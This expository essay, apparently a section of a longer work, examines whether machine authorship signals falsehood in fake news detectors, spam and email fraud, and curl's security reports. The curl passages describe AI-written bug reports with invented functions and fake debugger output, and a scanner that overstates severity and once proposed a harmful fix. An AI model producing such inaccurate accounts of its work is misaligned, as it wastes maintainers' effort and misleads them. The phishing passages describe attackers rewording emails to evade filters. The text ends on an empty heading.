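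The researchers trained ten detectors on true stories by people and false stories by both people and ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the detectors caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's fabrications but only 56% to 78% of the false stories written by people. They also labeled many of the true paraphrases fake. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa-large judged only 24.24% of these paraphrases correctly, and even the least biased of the ten got only 58% right.

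The training data contained no true machine-written stories, so anything typical of ChatGPT's prose was a reliable sign of falsehood in that data. Most of the style and vocabulary features the researchers measured differed more between ChatGPT's fabrications and true stories by people than between false and true stories by people. When they removed the telltale features from a simpler detector, it caught fewer of ChatGPT's fabrications (87%, down from 96%) and more of the human ones (54%, up from 47%), but it also wrongly flagged more true stories by people.

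Adding true ChatGPT paraphrases to the training data worked much better. RoBERTa-large then judged 90.70% of such paraphrases correctly, and it also caught more human-written false stories. The comparison did not include accuracy on true human-written stories, but a later experiment suggests that the added data made it worse.

### How a detector learns origin as a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but has no necessary connection to that label. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) showed how a detector's shortcut changes with the mix of training articles. They simulated three periods: "Human Legacy", in which people wrote all the true news used in training; "Transitional Coexistence", in which machines wrote half of it; and "Machine Dominance", in which machines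 wrote all of it. Within each period, the researchers varied the machine-written share of the false news from 0% to 100%.

The table shows the percentage of celebrity stories that RoBERTa-large judged correctly after training on different mixes.

| Machine share of true training news | Machine share of false training news | True, by people | True, by machine | False, by people | False, by machine |
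|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| 0% | 33% | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 |
| 0% | 100% | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| 50% | 0% | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 33% | 18.1 | 89.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 85.4 | 85.7 | 43.7 | 99.5 |

The first two columns give b and m for the training data. In the third row, b is zero and m is 100%, as in Grover's benchmark. The detector trained on this data caught nearly every machine-written false story, so it would have scored very well on a Grover-style test. But it missed 88% of the false stories written by people and called 80% of the true machine-written ones fake.

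The shortcut also works in reverse. When machines wrote all the true training news and people wrote all the false news, the detector treated machine authorship as a sign of truth. It caught only 4.41% of machine-written falsehoods and labeled 71% of human-written true stories as fake. When a third of the false training news was machine-written, the detector caught 98.04% of machine-written falsehoods, because machine authorship no longer implied truth. But the training data still had no true stories by people, so human authorship still implied falsehood, and the detector labeled 82% of such stories as fake.

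When m and b are both 50%, knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a story doesn't help predict whether it is true. In that setting, the detector correctly judged 86.8% of true machine-written stories, up from 19.5% when m was 50% and b was zero. But its accuracy on true stories by people fell from 80.7% to 66.6%, a drop that the earlier comparison left out.

Suppose a screener uses the detector from the table's second row on 1,000 stories. Of these, 100 are false, and machines wrote half of the false ones. If people wrote all 900 true stories, then at the table's rates the detector flags 90 false stories and 204 true ones, so 31% of flagged stories are false. If machines paraphrased half the true stories, it flags the same 90 false stories but 455 true ones, and the share drops to 17%. With the detector from the first row, which was trained only on human writing, the share drops only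 from 36% to 33%.

### What to train on, and how far the advice goes

Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training a detector only on human-written news, both true and false, when nobody knows how much of the incoming news will be machine-written. Such a detector can't learn to use origin as a shortcut, because people wrote all of its training stories. In the researchers' data, it correctly judged 78% to 85% of each kind of story (true and false, by people and by machines). But a detector trained only on machine-written news missed more than half of the false stories by people. If machine-written stories do go into the training set, the researchers advise keeping their share lower than it will be in the news the detector screens.

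The even results depend partly on the model. Trained on the same human-written stories, a detector based on ALBERT-large caught only 59% of human-written false stories. The kind of news had a larger effect, and RoBERTa-large correctly judged 84% of true human-written articles on celebrity news but only 31% on political news. The true political articles were about ten times as long as the false ones, which may explain some of the drop.

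Su and colleagues suggest adding some machine-written stories to the training data when a detector will be used on unfamiliar kinds of news, because this narrowed the drop in accuracy. But a smaller drop did not always mean higher accuracy. On true political articles written by people, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell less after mixed training, but it started lower and ended lower, at 22%. The model did better on the other three kinds of political story.

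ChatGPT invented the false stories from headlines but paraphrased the true ones from complete articles, and the inventions tended to be shorter. A detector could therefore learn to tell inventions from paraphrases without learning to tell false stories from true ones. Schuster's CNN test avoided this problem by having the model write true and false answers in the same way. The experiments also left out stories that a person and a model had written together, which the researchers considered more likely in practice.

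### How little an AI flag would have caught

These experiments set the machine-written share of false news in advance. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, estimated that share for real posts. They used MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts, each matched to a claim that professional fact-checkers had examined. Most of the posts with a clear verdict were false or misleading. The researchers counted a post as machine-generated only if one of two detectors was completely confident and the other did not completely disagree.

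By this count, 0.93% of posts from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023 were machine-generated. A platform that removed every flagged post in the 2023 collection would have left more than 98% of it online. The share was higher in some languages, at 4.7% in Polish and 4.2% in French.

Some of the flags behind the 1.85% figure were probably wrong. Macko and colleagues concluded that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were machine-generated, because at least 93% of their method's flags were correct on test collections. But half the texts in the collection that produced the 93% figure were machine-written. Machine-written text is rarer among real posts, so a smaller share of the flags there must be correct. If the 0.93% flagged in 2021 were all false positives, about half the flags in 2023 were wrong too. The method also missed between 1% and 50% of the machine-written text in the tests. Correcting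 for both errors, as the web studies did, gives a true share of roughly 1% to 2%.

A looser method, based on each detector's average score, produced estimates from 1.5% to 15%. The higher end deserves less weight because it comes from a detector that already gave posts from 2021 an average score of 0.27.

The study also allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio outside the laboratory. Detectors flagged 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers rated false as machine-written, compared with 0.76% of those rated true. The ratio is 1.8, but it is based on about six flagged true posts. In a separate collection of news articles about US elections from 2023, 3.27% of fake articles and 2.61% of real ones were flagged, a ratio of 1.25. With that ratio, a flag would raise a 10% chance that an article is fake to about 12%. Because the detectors make errors, actual machine authorship may have been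 somewhat more informative than a flag.

This evidence predates much of the growth in AI writing on the web. Liars have presumably adopted AI further since then, but so have honest publishers. Fact-checkers also choose claims that are spreading widely or look suspicious, so their files aren't a random sample of falsehoods.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer test collections are less likely to equate "machine-written" with "false". For instance, the 2026 benchmark *Many Ways to Be Fake* covers false stories that people and models produce together by several methods. But detectors can still learn shortcuts from these collections.

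*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 16 collections of true and false items. The researchers used a language model to rewrite items so that one kind of wording went with falsehood in training and with truth in the test. The accuracy of a detector based on DeBERTa fell from 80.2% to 11.2%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to judge items by their wording. The accuracy of two general-purpose language models hardly changed, because they were not trained on the task and so could not learn this shortcut, but it was only 54% and 59% to begin with. A complete reversal is a worst case that a screener would seldom meet.

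As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose having a language model paraphrase and summarise the text and even out its emotional tone. This made detectors more robust across the 16 collections. It also reverses the usual screening logic, because it gives true and false items alike a machine style instead of treating that style as a sign of falsehood.

The best evidence against Schuster's conclusion is in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Its method, LIFE, prompts a language model to rewrite an article as fake news and records the probability the model assigns to each original word. Words from false articles tend to get higher probabilities. A classifier trained on these probabilities separated true celebrity stories from false ones with 93.7% accuracy. All the stories were machine-written, so the classifier could not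 have relied on authorship.

LIFE's results show that machine-written true and false stories can differ in detectable ways. They don't establish that LIFE detects falsehood, because ChatGPT invented the false stories and paraphrased the true ones. A simple text classifier from 2014 reached 79% on the same stories, which suggests that the two kinds of writing are easy to tell apart. LIFE scored 89% on a collection that mixed human and machine writing, nearly as high as on the ChatGPT stories. A stricter test, like Schuster's, would have one model write both true and false statements from the same instructions, but these experiments didn't include one.

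By 2026, a screener could ask a leading model whether an article was true. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four such models on articles without access to outside sources. GPT-5.2's rate of wrongly calling real news fake was 8.8 percentage points higher for entertainment news than for hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 10.1 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news made little consistent difference, so wording alone didn't explain the gap. In some of the errors Lai examined, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as an entertainment fact-checker roughly halved its false positives, but the same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2.

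Lai's test shows that a model that classifies news as true or false from the text alone may rely on a proxy other than authorship, in this case the kind of news. The test did not compare human with machine authorship, so it can't show whether the old bias against AI text has gone.

Readers do no better at using authorship as a guide. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated news items separately for origin and truth, and could not reliably tell machine-written items from human ones. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people recognised false AI text as machine-written 58.6% of the time, but true AI text only 44.6%. They may have been using the same shortcut in reverse, assuming that a machine wrote the stories that seemed false.

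### Checking the claim

A fact-checker looks for evidence about a text's claims, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the text. But fact-checking takes a lot of work. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do that work. They gave 15 models about 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

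Without outside sources, the standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models, which rarely cited any page, did worse with search than without it. The largest gains came when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, which raised scores by 233% on average and brought GPT-4o's to 0.90.

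The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the six supplied for each claim included one of the matching article 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the right article and copying its rating. This is still useful to a platform, because people often repeat false claims in new wording, and a match with an earlier fact-check is much better evidence than an AI flag. But a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles claims that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and their models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores from memory don't show what current models can do.

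New claims matter most in an emergency, when there is little evidence to check them against and a quick test of authorship is most tempting. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in disaster posts, points out that a real victim may use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar. A filter that rejected machine-written posts could block that victim's report and let through a false rumour typed by hand.

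## Spam and business email fraud

By April 2025, AI was writing about half of spam, compared with only about 1% or 2% of the fact-checked social media posts from 2023. The spam figure is m. Designing an email filter also requires b, the machine-written share of legitimate email, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of it.

### Half of spam, a seventh of business email fraud

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda. Some of the emails were spam (unsolicited bulk mail), and others were attempts at business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, typically to get a senior employee to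 transfer money.

The researchers ran three detection methods. They measured false positives on emails from before ChatGPT's release, as Stack Exchange had done with old posts, and measured how much AI text each method missed using emails they generated themselves.

All three methods showed attackers using AI more and more after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise method, the researchers estimated that AI wrote about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email fraud in April 2025. They present these figures as minimums.

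The AI-generated share of spam rose gradually until early 2024, shot up in March 2024 and fluctuated from July, according to Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*. The study counted messages, not senders, so the sudden jump may mean that a few bulk senders changed their tools.

The corpus contains only mail that Barracuda recognised as unwanted. If AI helps messages get past filters, the mail Barracuda missed contains more AI text than the mail it caught, and the true m is higher. AegisAI, which sells email security, claims in its press release *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* that AI-written attacks evade traditional filters at nearly twice the rate of human-written ones, which is consistent with a higher m.

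AI was much rarer in business email fraud than in spam. Greenberg suggests that impersonating someone may still require human skill. The detector could also account for part of the gap, because a three-line fraudulent email contains little text to analyze.

Other published values of m are much higher. An industry report found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), cites this figure. "Signs of AI use" could include even a human draft with grammar corrected by AI.

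### Cleaner English and many versions

In Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), Hao and colleagues describe the AI-written emails as more formal and sophisticated than the others, with fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded copies of one another. Barracuda thinks the attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks, as marketers do with advertisements. They may also have reworded the emails to evade filters that block repeated text.

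The AI-written emails conveyed no more urgency than the rest. Hao says in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers were mostly improving the quality of their emails, not changing their strategies.

The finding about grammar is partly circular. If a detector is more likely to flag polished text as AI-written, it will label clumsy AI emails as human, and the emails it labels as AI will be more polished than AI-written email as a whole. The finding about urgency is less open to this objection because an urgent email can be clumsy or polished.

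Tailoring, rather than polish, seems to make people click. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 7,700 participants received emails. Messages that a model tailored using personal information from web searches got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Whether a person or a model wrote the generic messages made no difference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), human experts and a fully automated system both achieved a click rate of 54%, but AI reduced the cost of tailoring an email to each victim.

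### The same flag could point in opposite directions

Honest people use AI for email. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a Microsoft survey in which 64% of people using the company's AI assistant, Copilot, said it helped them spend less time processing email. It also cites an experiment at 66 firms in which workers with an AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. But an assistant can save time by summarising incoming mail, so neither result shows what share of sent messages AI wrote.

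*E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) points out that public email datasets don't represent current mail, so they can't fill the gap. Most current mail is private.

The nearest substitute for data on work email is the 24% that Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave as their upper figure for corporate press releases in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. It's a poor substitute because a press release is a polished public document, while a typical work email may be two lines to a colleague. The 24% is also a share of text, not of messages.

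If b is nevertheless 24% for email, a perfect detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.51/0.24, or 2.1, for spam and 0.14/0.24, or 0.6, for business email fraud. The flag would roughly double the odds that a message is spam and cut the odds that it is business email fraud by about 40%. The table shows how both ratios depend on b.

| Machine-made share of legitimate email (b) | Likelihood ratio for spam (m = 51%) | Likelihood ratio for business email fraud (m = 14%) |
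|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| 14% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 24% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| 51% | 1.0 | 0.27 |

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 20,000 are spam, 20 are attempts at business email fraud and the rest are legitimate. If 24% of the legitimate emails are machine-written, a perfect detector of machine-written text flags 10,200 spam messages, about 19,200 legitimate ones and three of the fraud attempts. A filter that blocked every flagged message would block almost two legitimate messages for each spam message and let through 17 of the 20 fraud attempts. Checking flagged mail first would also be a poor way for security staff to find fraud, because an unflagged message is about 2.6 times as likely to be fraudulent.

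I would not lean hard on this reversal, though, 

because the two ratios really need two different values of b. Spam competes for attention with honest marketing mail, which AI may write more often than it writes press releases. A fake note from the finance director has to pass among real notes from finance directors, where AI may be rarer. If b were 40% for marketing mail and 10% for internal notes, the ratios would be 1.3 and 1.4, and the flag would be equally feeble for both.

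The 14% is also a minimum. If the detector caught only 58% of the AI-written frauds, the true m would be 24%, the same as b, and authorship would carry no information. With the same b, the industry figure of 82.6% would give a ratio of 3.4, not far below the ceiling of 4.2.

Barracuda or any large email provider could measure how strongly a machine-authorship flag indicates malicious mail by running one detector on malicious and legitimate mail from the same month. The share of malicious mail flagged, divided by the share of legitimate mail flagged, is the flag's likelihood ratio, which already accounts for the detector's errors.

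### Bad grammar as a lost cue

For years the usual advice was to distrust an email full of mistakes. Many scammers wrote in a language that wasn't their own, while a bank or a large supplier generally proofread its letters. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) now tells readers to forget about typos and bad grammar.

That goes a little too far. Suppose mistakes used to appear in 40% of scam emails and 8% of legitimate ones, a ratio of 5. If AI then cleans up half of the scams and a quarter of the legitimate emails, mistakes remain in 20% and 6%, and the ratio is still 3.3. Bad grammar would still be a warning, but it would expose half as many scams. Correct grammar would also be less reassuring, since its ratio would go from 0.65 to 0.85. (These numbers are invented, and scammers who write badly probably use AI more than those who write well,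 which would weaken the cue further.)

A filter that treats AI-polished writing as suspicious reverses the old rule that poor English suggests fraud. An honest supplier whose imperfect English would have failed the old test would also fail the new one after using ChatGPT to improve it.

### Traces in the code

Luke Wescott, who writes for the email security company Sublime Security, nevertheless makes a good case for using signs of AI to strengthen detections already supported by other evidence. Wescott set out to show how hard it is to find malicious email from such signs, and accepts that most AI-generated content is harmless, but found some of the traces in real attacks too useful to ignore.

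Most of these traces are in the HTML, the code that controls an email's layout. Programmers can leave comments there that the recipient never sees, and a model's comments sometimes include its replies to the attacker. One scam about payments for cloud storage, which had already got past a major email provider, contained the comment "Styles removed as requested". Other comments included "Keeping exact same structure" and instructions for the sender to insert a logo.

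Wescott describes such traces without giving their rates in honest mail, but the descriptions are enough to rank them roughly by rarity. Off-centre text is common in honest emails built from templates, as surely are rounded corners and colour gradients. Placeholders such as "[Your Name]" often cause false positives, because well-meaning people also send half-finished AI drafts. Code comments that answer a prompt should be rarer, though a marketer who has a model build a newsletter and never reads the code will send them too.

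The most telling trace is a yellow highlight behind the word "Google" in a fake security alert. According to Wescott, the attacker searched a Gmail account for real Google alerts, took a screenshot with the search term still highlighted, and gave it to a model, which copied the highlight as part of the design. Google has no reason to rebuild its own alerts from screenshots, so b is close to zero for this trace, however many honest companies use AI, because the highlight shows that the alert was copied. A gift card scam with a CVS logo that a model had redrawn in HTML is similar, since the pharmacy chain has no need to redraw its own logo.

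Another email contained a reminder to "swap the localhost URL before sending to live targets". (A localhost address points to the user's own computer.) The reminder is good evidence of malicious intent, although a firm hired to test a client's staff with fake phishing emails might leave the same one.

Wescott also published a search rule for finding such emails. It requires two of ten AI traces and a language classifier that flags the message as an attempt to steal login details. The classifier provides most of the evidence of intent. One of the ten traces matches any comment containing "footer" or "navigation", and human web developers often write such comments. Wescott doesn't report the most useful figure, which is how many attacks the rule finds that other detections miss.

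Microsoft's analysis of a campaign it detected on 18 August 2025, which Wescott summarises, offers evidence both for and against treating machine authorship as a warning sign. The attackers sought login details from US organisations and hid their code in an SVG file, an image format that can also carry programs. Microsoft's AI tool, Security Copilot, classified the code as written by a model, based on its long descriptive names with random endings, over-engineered structure, needless technical elements, formulaic disguise and wordy comments. Microsoft suggested that such features could become new detection signals. But disguised code in an image is suspicious whether a person or a model wrote it, and Microsoft had caught the attack through ordinary signs, including an email that the sender had addressed to itself with the real recipients hidden, and a redirect to another site.

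Wescott expects useful traces of this kind to disappear within weeks or months. An attacker can remove the comments by telling the model not to write any, though many don't bother. Publishing a list of traces presumably speeds up their loss, which is why Stack Overflow's moderators kept theirs secret. It may even turn some traces into signs of honest mail. Suppose a comment appears in 2% of scams and 0.1% of honest mail, making it 20 times as common in scams. If attackers read about it and cut their share to 0.05%, while honest marketers change nothing, it becomes half as common in scams as in honest mail.

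Skilled attackers may leave no trace of AI use in their work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a malware framework that analysts first took for the work of a coordinated team. They learned that one developer had built it with a commercial AI tool from the developer's security lapse, not from the code.

### Sender, links and money

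The traces in HTML help least against business email fraud, because these emails need no layout. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that conversational attacks, which ask the victim to reply or take some routine business step, made up 18% of identified malicious email in 2025. Tools that inspect links and attachments have little to check in such emails.

Links have become weaker evidence elsewhere too. In TechNadu's *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025*, 76% of the phishing attacks covered used a web address that appeared in no other attack, so a list of known bad addresses would not have stopped them. A filter can still detect when a message that claims to be from a bank links to a site the bank doesn't own.

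Checking the sender has a similar gap. Email authentication confirms that a message came from its claimed domain, but AegisAI says 72.6% of successful AI attacks passed it because the attackers were using legitimate accounts they had broken into. This figure makes authentication look less effective than it is, because it leaves out the attacks that authentication helped to stop.

A model that reads the whole message can consider what the sender is requesting. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy across 381 emails, with no false positives. The test was small, so even if half of the emails were honest, the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.6%. The model was screening for phishing, not AI authorship, so honest AI use doesn't by itself count against the sender. Tailored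 attacks may be harder to catch, since *PiMRef* (2025) found that AI-written emails based on a victim's profile escaped almost all the detectors it tested.

The request for money is the sign of fraud that is hardest to remove. An attacker can fix the grammar, delete the comments and write from a real account, but must eventually ask for a payment or a change of bank details. Honest suppliers constantly ask for payments, so the request alone is weak evidence. New bank details are much rarer. Suppose one email in 10,000 is a fraud, and new bank details appear in 60% of business email frauds and 0.1% of legitimate emails. An email with new bank details then has about a 5.7% chance of being fraudulent. Suppose also that an AI flag is 0.6 times as likely on a fraudulent email as on a legitimate one. If the two signs are independent, the flag lowers the chance of fraud to about 3.5%, and its absence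 raises it to about 6.4%.

In all three cases, the sensible response is to telephone the supplier before paying, using a number from the company's own records. The call takes a few minutes and could prevent a very large loss. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, warns in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) that cheap voice cloning will make impersonation more effective, so an incoming call that confirms the new account may be part of the fraud.

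## Security bug reports to the curl project

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have better figures on AI-written messages than anyone has published for email. They investigate every security report to decide whether it is correct, and they have a good idea of how many involve AI. In 2025 an obviously AI-written report was almost certain to be worthless, but by spring 2026 nearly all the good reports involved AI too.

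### The bug bounty

curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that there are about 30 billion installations, so a serious flaw could expose almost anyone. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which means that it paid outsiders for finding security flaws. They sent their reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many organisations. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, gives the rewards as $500 for a flaw of low severity and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

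A report may describe a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), an ordinary bug that endangers nobody, or nothing real. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), Stenberg counted 415 reports up to then. The maintainers had confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The remaining two-thirds were neither, but they had rarely wasted much of the maintainers' time because they were easy to recognise as invalid.

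Six years into the bounty, Stenberg posted new totals on social media. Of 520 reports, 78 (still 15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term for worthless model-written reports.

### Flaws in code that did not exist

In May 2025 a reporter claimed to have found a way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. But the report attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told the audience at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

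These reports took longer to reject than earlier worthless ones because they looked better. One from December 2023 was neat, in good English, and proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the reported flaw, then spent part of the day asking questions before he closed the report.

Stenberg learned to recognise the style of machine-written reports. According to Brockmeier, the signs included excessive politeness, perfect English, capital letters throughout the title, and bullet points in threes. When Stenberg asked a question, the reply would begin by agreeing with him and apologising.

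In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Daniel Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. At two reports a week, that is two or three vulnerabilities in half a year. He had said in May that curl had yet to see a valid report made with AI help. If that was still true in July, any report that showed signs of AI use was invalid.

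But discarding every report with signs of AI use would not have solved the problem. Of 100 reports, 80 would have remained, and only five of those (6%) would have been genuine, compared with 15% in earlier years. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", which was just as bad but showed no clear trace of AI. Stenberg (2025) later suspected that many of the people who sent it had also been misled by AI and had written up its findings in their own words. If so, the maintainers were recognising only the careless AI users and could not tell how common AI use was.

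### A question that only honest people answered

In May 2025 Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to prove that a person understood the report. He told the FOSDEM audience that the question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI.

Reporters who had used AI had an incentive to deny it when asked. Admitting it brought extra work and more suspicion, while lying had no consequences because the maintainers could not check the answer. Once dishonest reporters realized this, a "yes" mainly identified people who were willing to tell the truth. Stack Exchange's short-lived rule that only a voluntary admission proved AI use had the same weakness.

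The project also banned people who sent slop, but they could open new accounts. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report, which hardly matters to someone with a new account. Stenberg published a list of the worst reports and ridiculed their senders, which deterred some people but not enough. He considered charging a refundable fee, but thought it would create administrative work and deter some people with real findings.

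The project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the team confirmed less than 5% of reports in 2025, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

### When every report involves AI

The project took reports through GitHub, which hosts its code, during February. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March but no longer paid for reports. Stenberg said in *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost all of them used AI to some degree.

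| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | AI involvement |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 1.7 | 15% | First known cases in late 2023 |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | About 5% | About 20% recognised as AI slop |
| March and April 2026 | About 7 | 15% to 16% | Nearly all |

The weekly figure for spring 2026 comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, which mentions seven new reports that week. At that pace, about 50 reports arrived between 1 March and the April post, and about eight were confirmed vulnerabilities. With numbers this small, the underlying confirmation rate could have been from about 8% to 28%. The improvement lasted, though, as Stenberg implies in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the average for 2026 was still above 11% in November.

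The share of confirmed vulnerabilities also understates the improvement. Up to January 2024, about 34% of reports described a vulnerability or a lesser problem. In 2026, well over half did, including about 43% that described ordinary bugs.

Here the sign is AI assistance, which is broader than machine authorship because it includes help with wording, and the outcome is an invalid report. Suppose 200 reports arrive, 196 of them AI-assisted, and 31 of the 200 (15.5%) are valid. If the four reports without AI are all valid, then 27 of the 196 AI-assisted reports (13.8%) are valid. If those four are all invalid, then 31 of the 196 (15.8%) are valid. The likelihood ratio of AI assistance as a sign of an invalid report is therefore between 0.98 and 1.15, so a maintainer who learns that a report is AI-assisted learns almost nothing about whether it is valid.

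Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months and that all of them involved AI. By October, then, AI assistance appeared in 100% of both valid and invalid reports, so the ratio had become exactly 1. He added that AI use was generally easy to tell from the language, length and detail of a report. A detector would therefore have been right about nearly every report but would not have helped curl choose which ones to read.

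People still advise him to ignore AI reports. In 2026, that would have meant ignoring the report of CVE-2026-92392, one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. After an interrupted upload, curl could keep using memory it had already released, which might let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. An employee of the AI company Anthropic found the flaw with the company's scanning tool and reported it on 15 September. The project brought its next release forward to fix it.

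### Why the reports improved

Someone asked Stenberg on social media why report quality had changed so suddenly in March. Posting as bagder, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer isn't quite right, because the project had just ended its payments and changed platform twice.

HackerOne is unlikely to have caused the change in report quality, since both the slop of 2025 and the good reports of spring 2026 came through it. A month's absence from the platform may have broken some people's habits, but anyone who wanted to return could.

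The end of bounty payments is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Stenberg had blamed the bounty for attracting people who asked a chatbot for a flaw and hoped for a reward. In February, after the bounty ended, he saw the number of reports fall substantially, though the move to GitHub may have contributed. But reports then returned at twice the 2025 rate, even though curl no longer paid for them. Payments don't fully explain the slop either. Other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful increase in reports during 2025, while someone at FOSDEM described a 600% rise in bad reports at a project that had never paid. Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it can't explain why so many people started sending good reports.

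The best evidence that better tools explain the change is that other projects saw it too, without making curl's decisions. Tarreau (2026), who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that its security list used to get two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the increase was all slop. From the beginning of 2026 the list got five to ten a day, and most were correct. The kernel's improvement began before curl stopped paying. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Git, told Stenberg that they saw the trend too, but this was an informal poll, and people who hadn't seen the trend had less reason to reply.

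A change in who was reporting probably also contributed. Even before March, skilled people who used AI tools and checked the results had found more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. Aisle, a security company whose staff work this way, found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, which Stenberg says is more than any other group or person has found. If such teams sent a larger share of the reports in 2026, the confirmed rate would have risen even if the chatbots that amateurs use had not improved.

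Stenberg hasn't published what share of reports were confirmed for each type of reporter. Because curl makes nearly all its HackerOne reports public, someone could check whether the accounts that sent nonsense in 2025 reported real flaws in 2026, although the people curl banned would be missing. Better tools are the most likely main cause of the improvement, and they would also have helped attract better reporters. The likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the cause.

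### Wrong reports and bad faith

These rates measure whether a report was correct, which is a poor measure of the sender's intent. Stenberg thought in 2025 that many people who sent slop believed they were helping, and that AI marketing had misled them. Even the person who sent the fake debugger output may not have known it was fake.

In January 2026 Stenberg made a separate complaint about bad faith. He wrote that many reporters twisted whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at length, but would not write a fix or help the project in other ways. Reporters can do this with a real bug, and nobody has counted those who do, so the recovery in the confirmed rate doesn't show that there are now fewer of them. AI use can't identify them either, because every report shows signs of it, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 for bad faith as well as for errors.

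Exaggeration has also become weaker evidence about the reporter, since model-written reports exaggerate even when nobody requests it. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, at the project's request. The maintainers confirmed five, or 11%. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they labeled far too many findings as vulnerabilities.

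### What the maintainers check now

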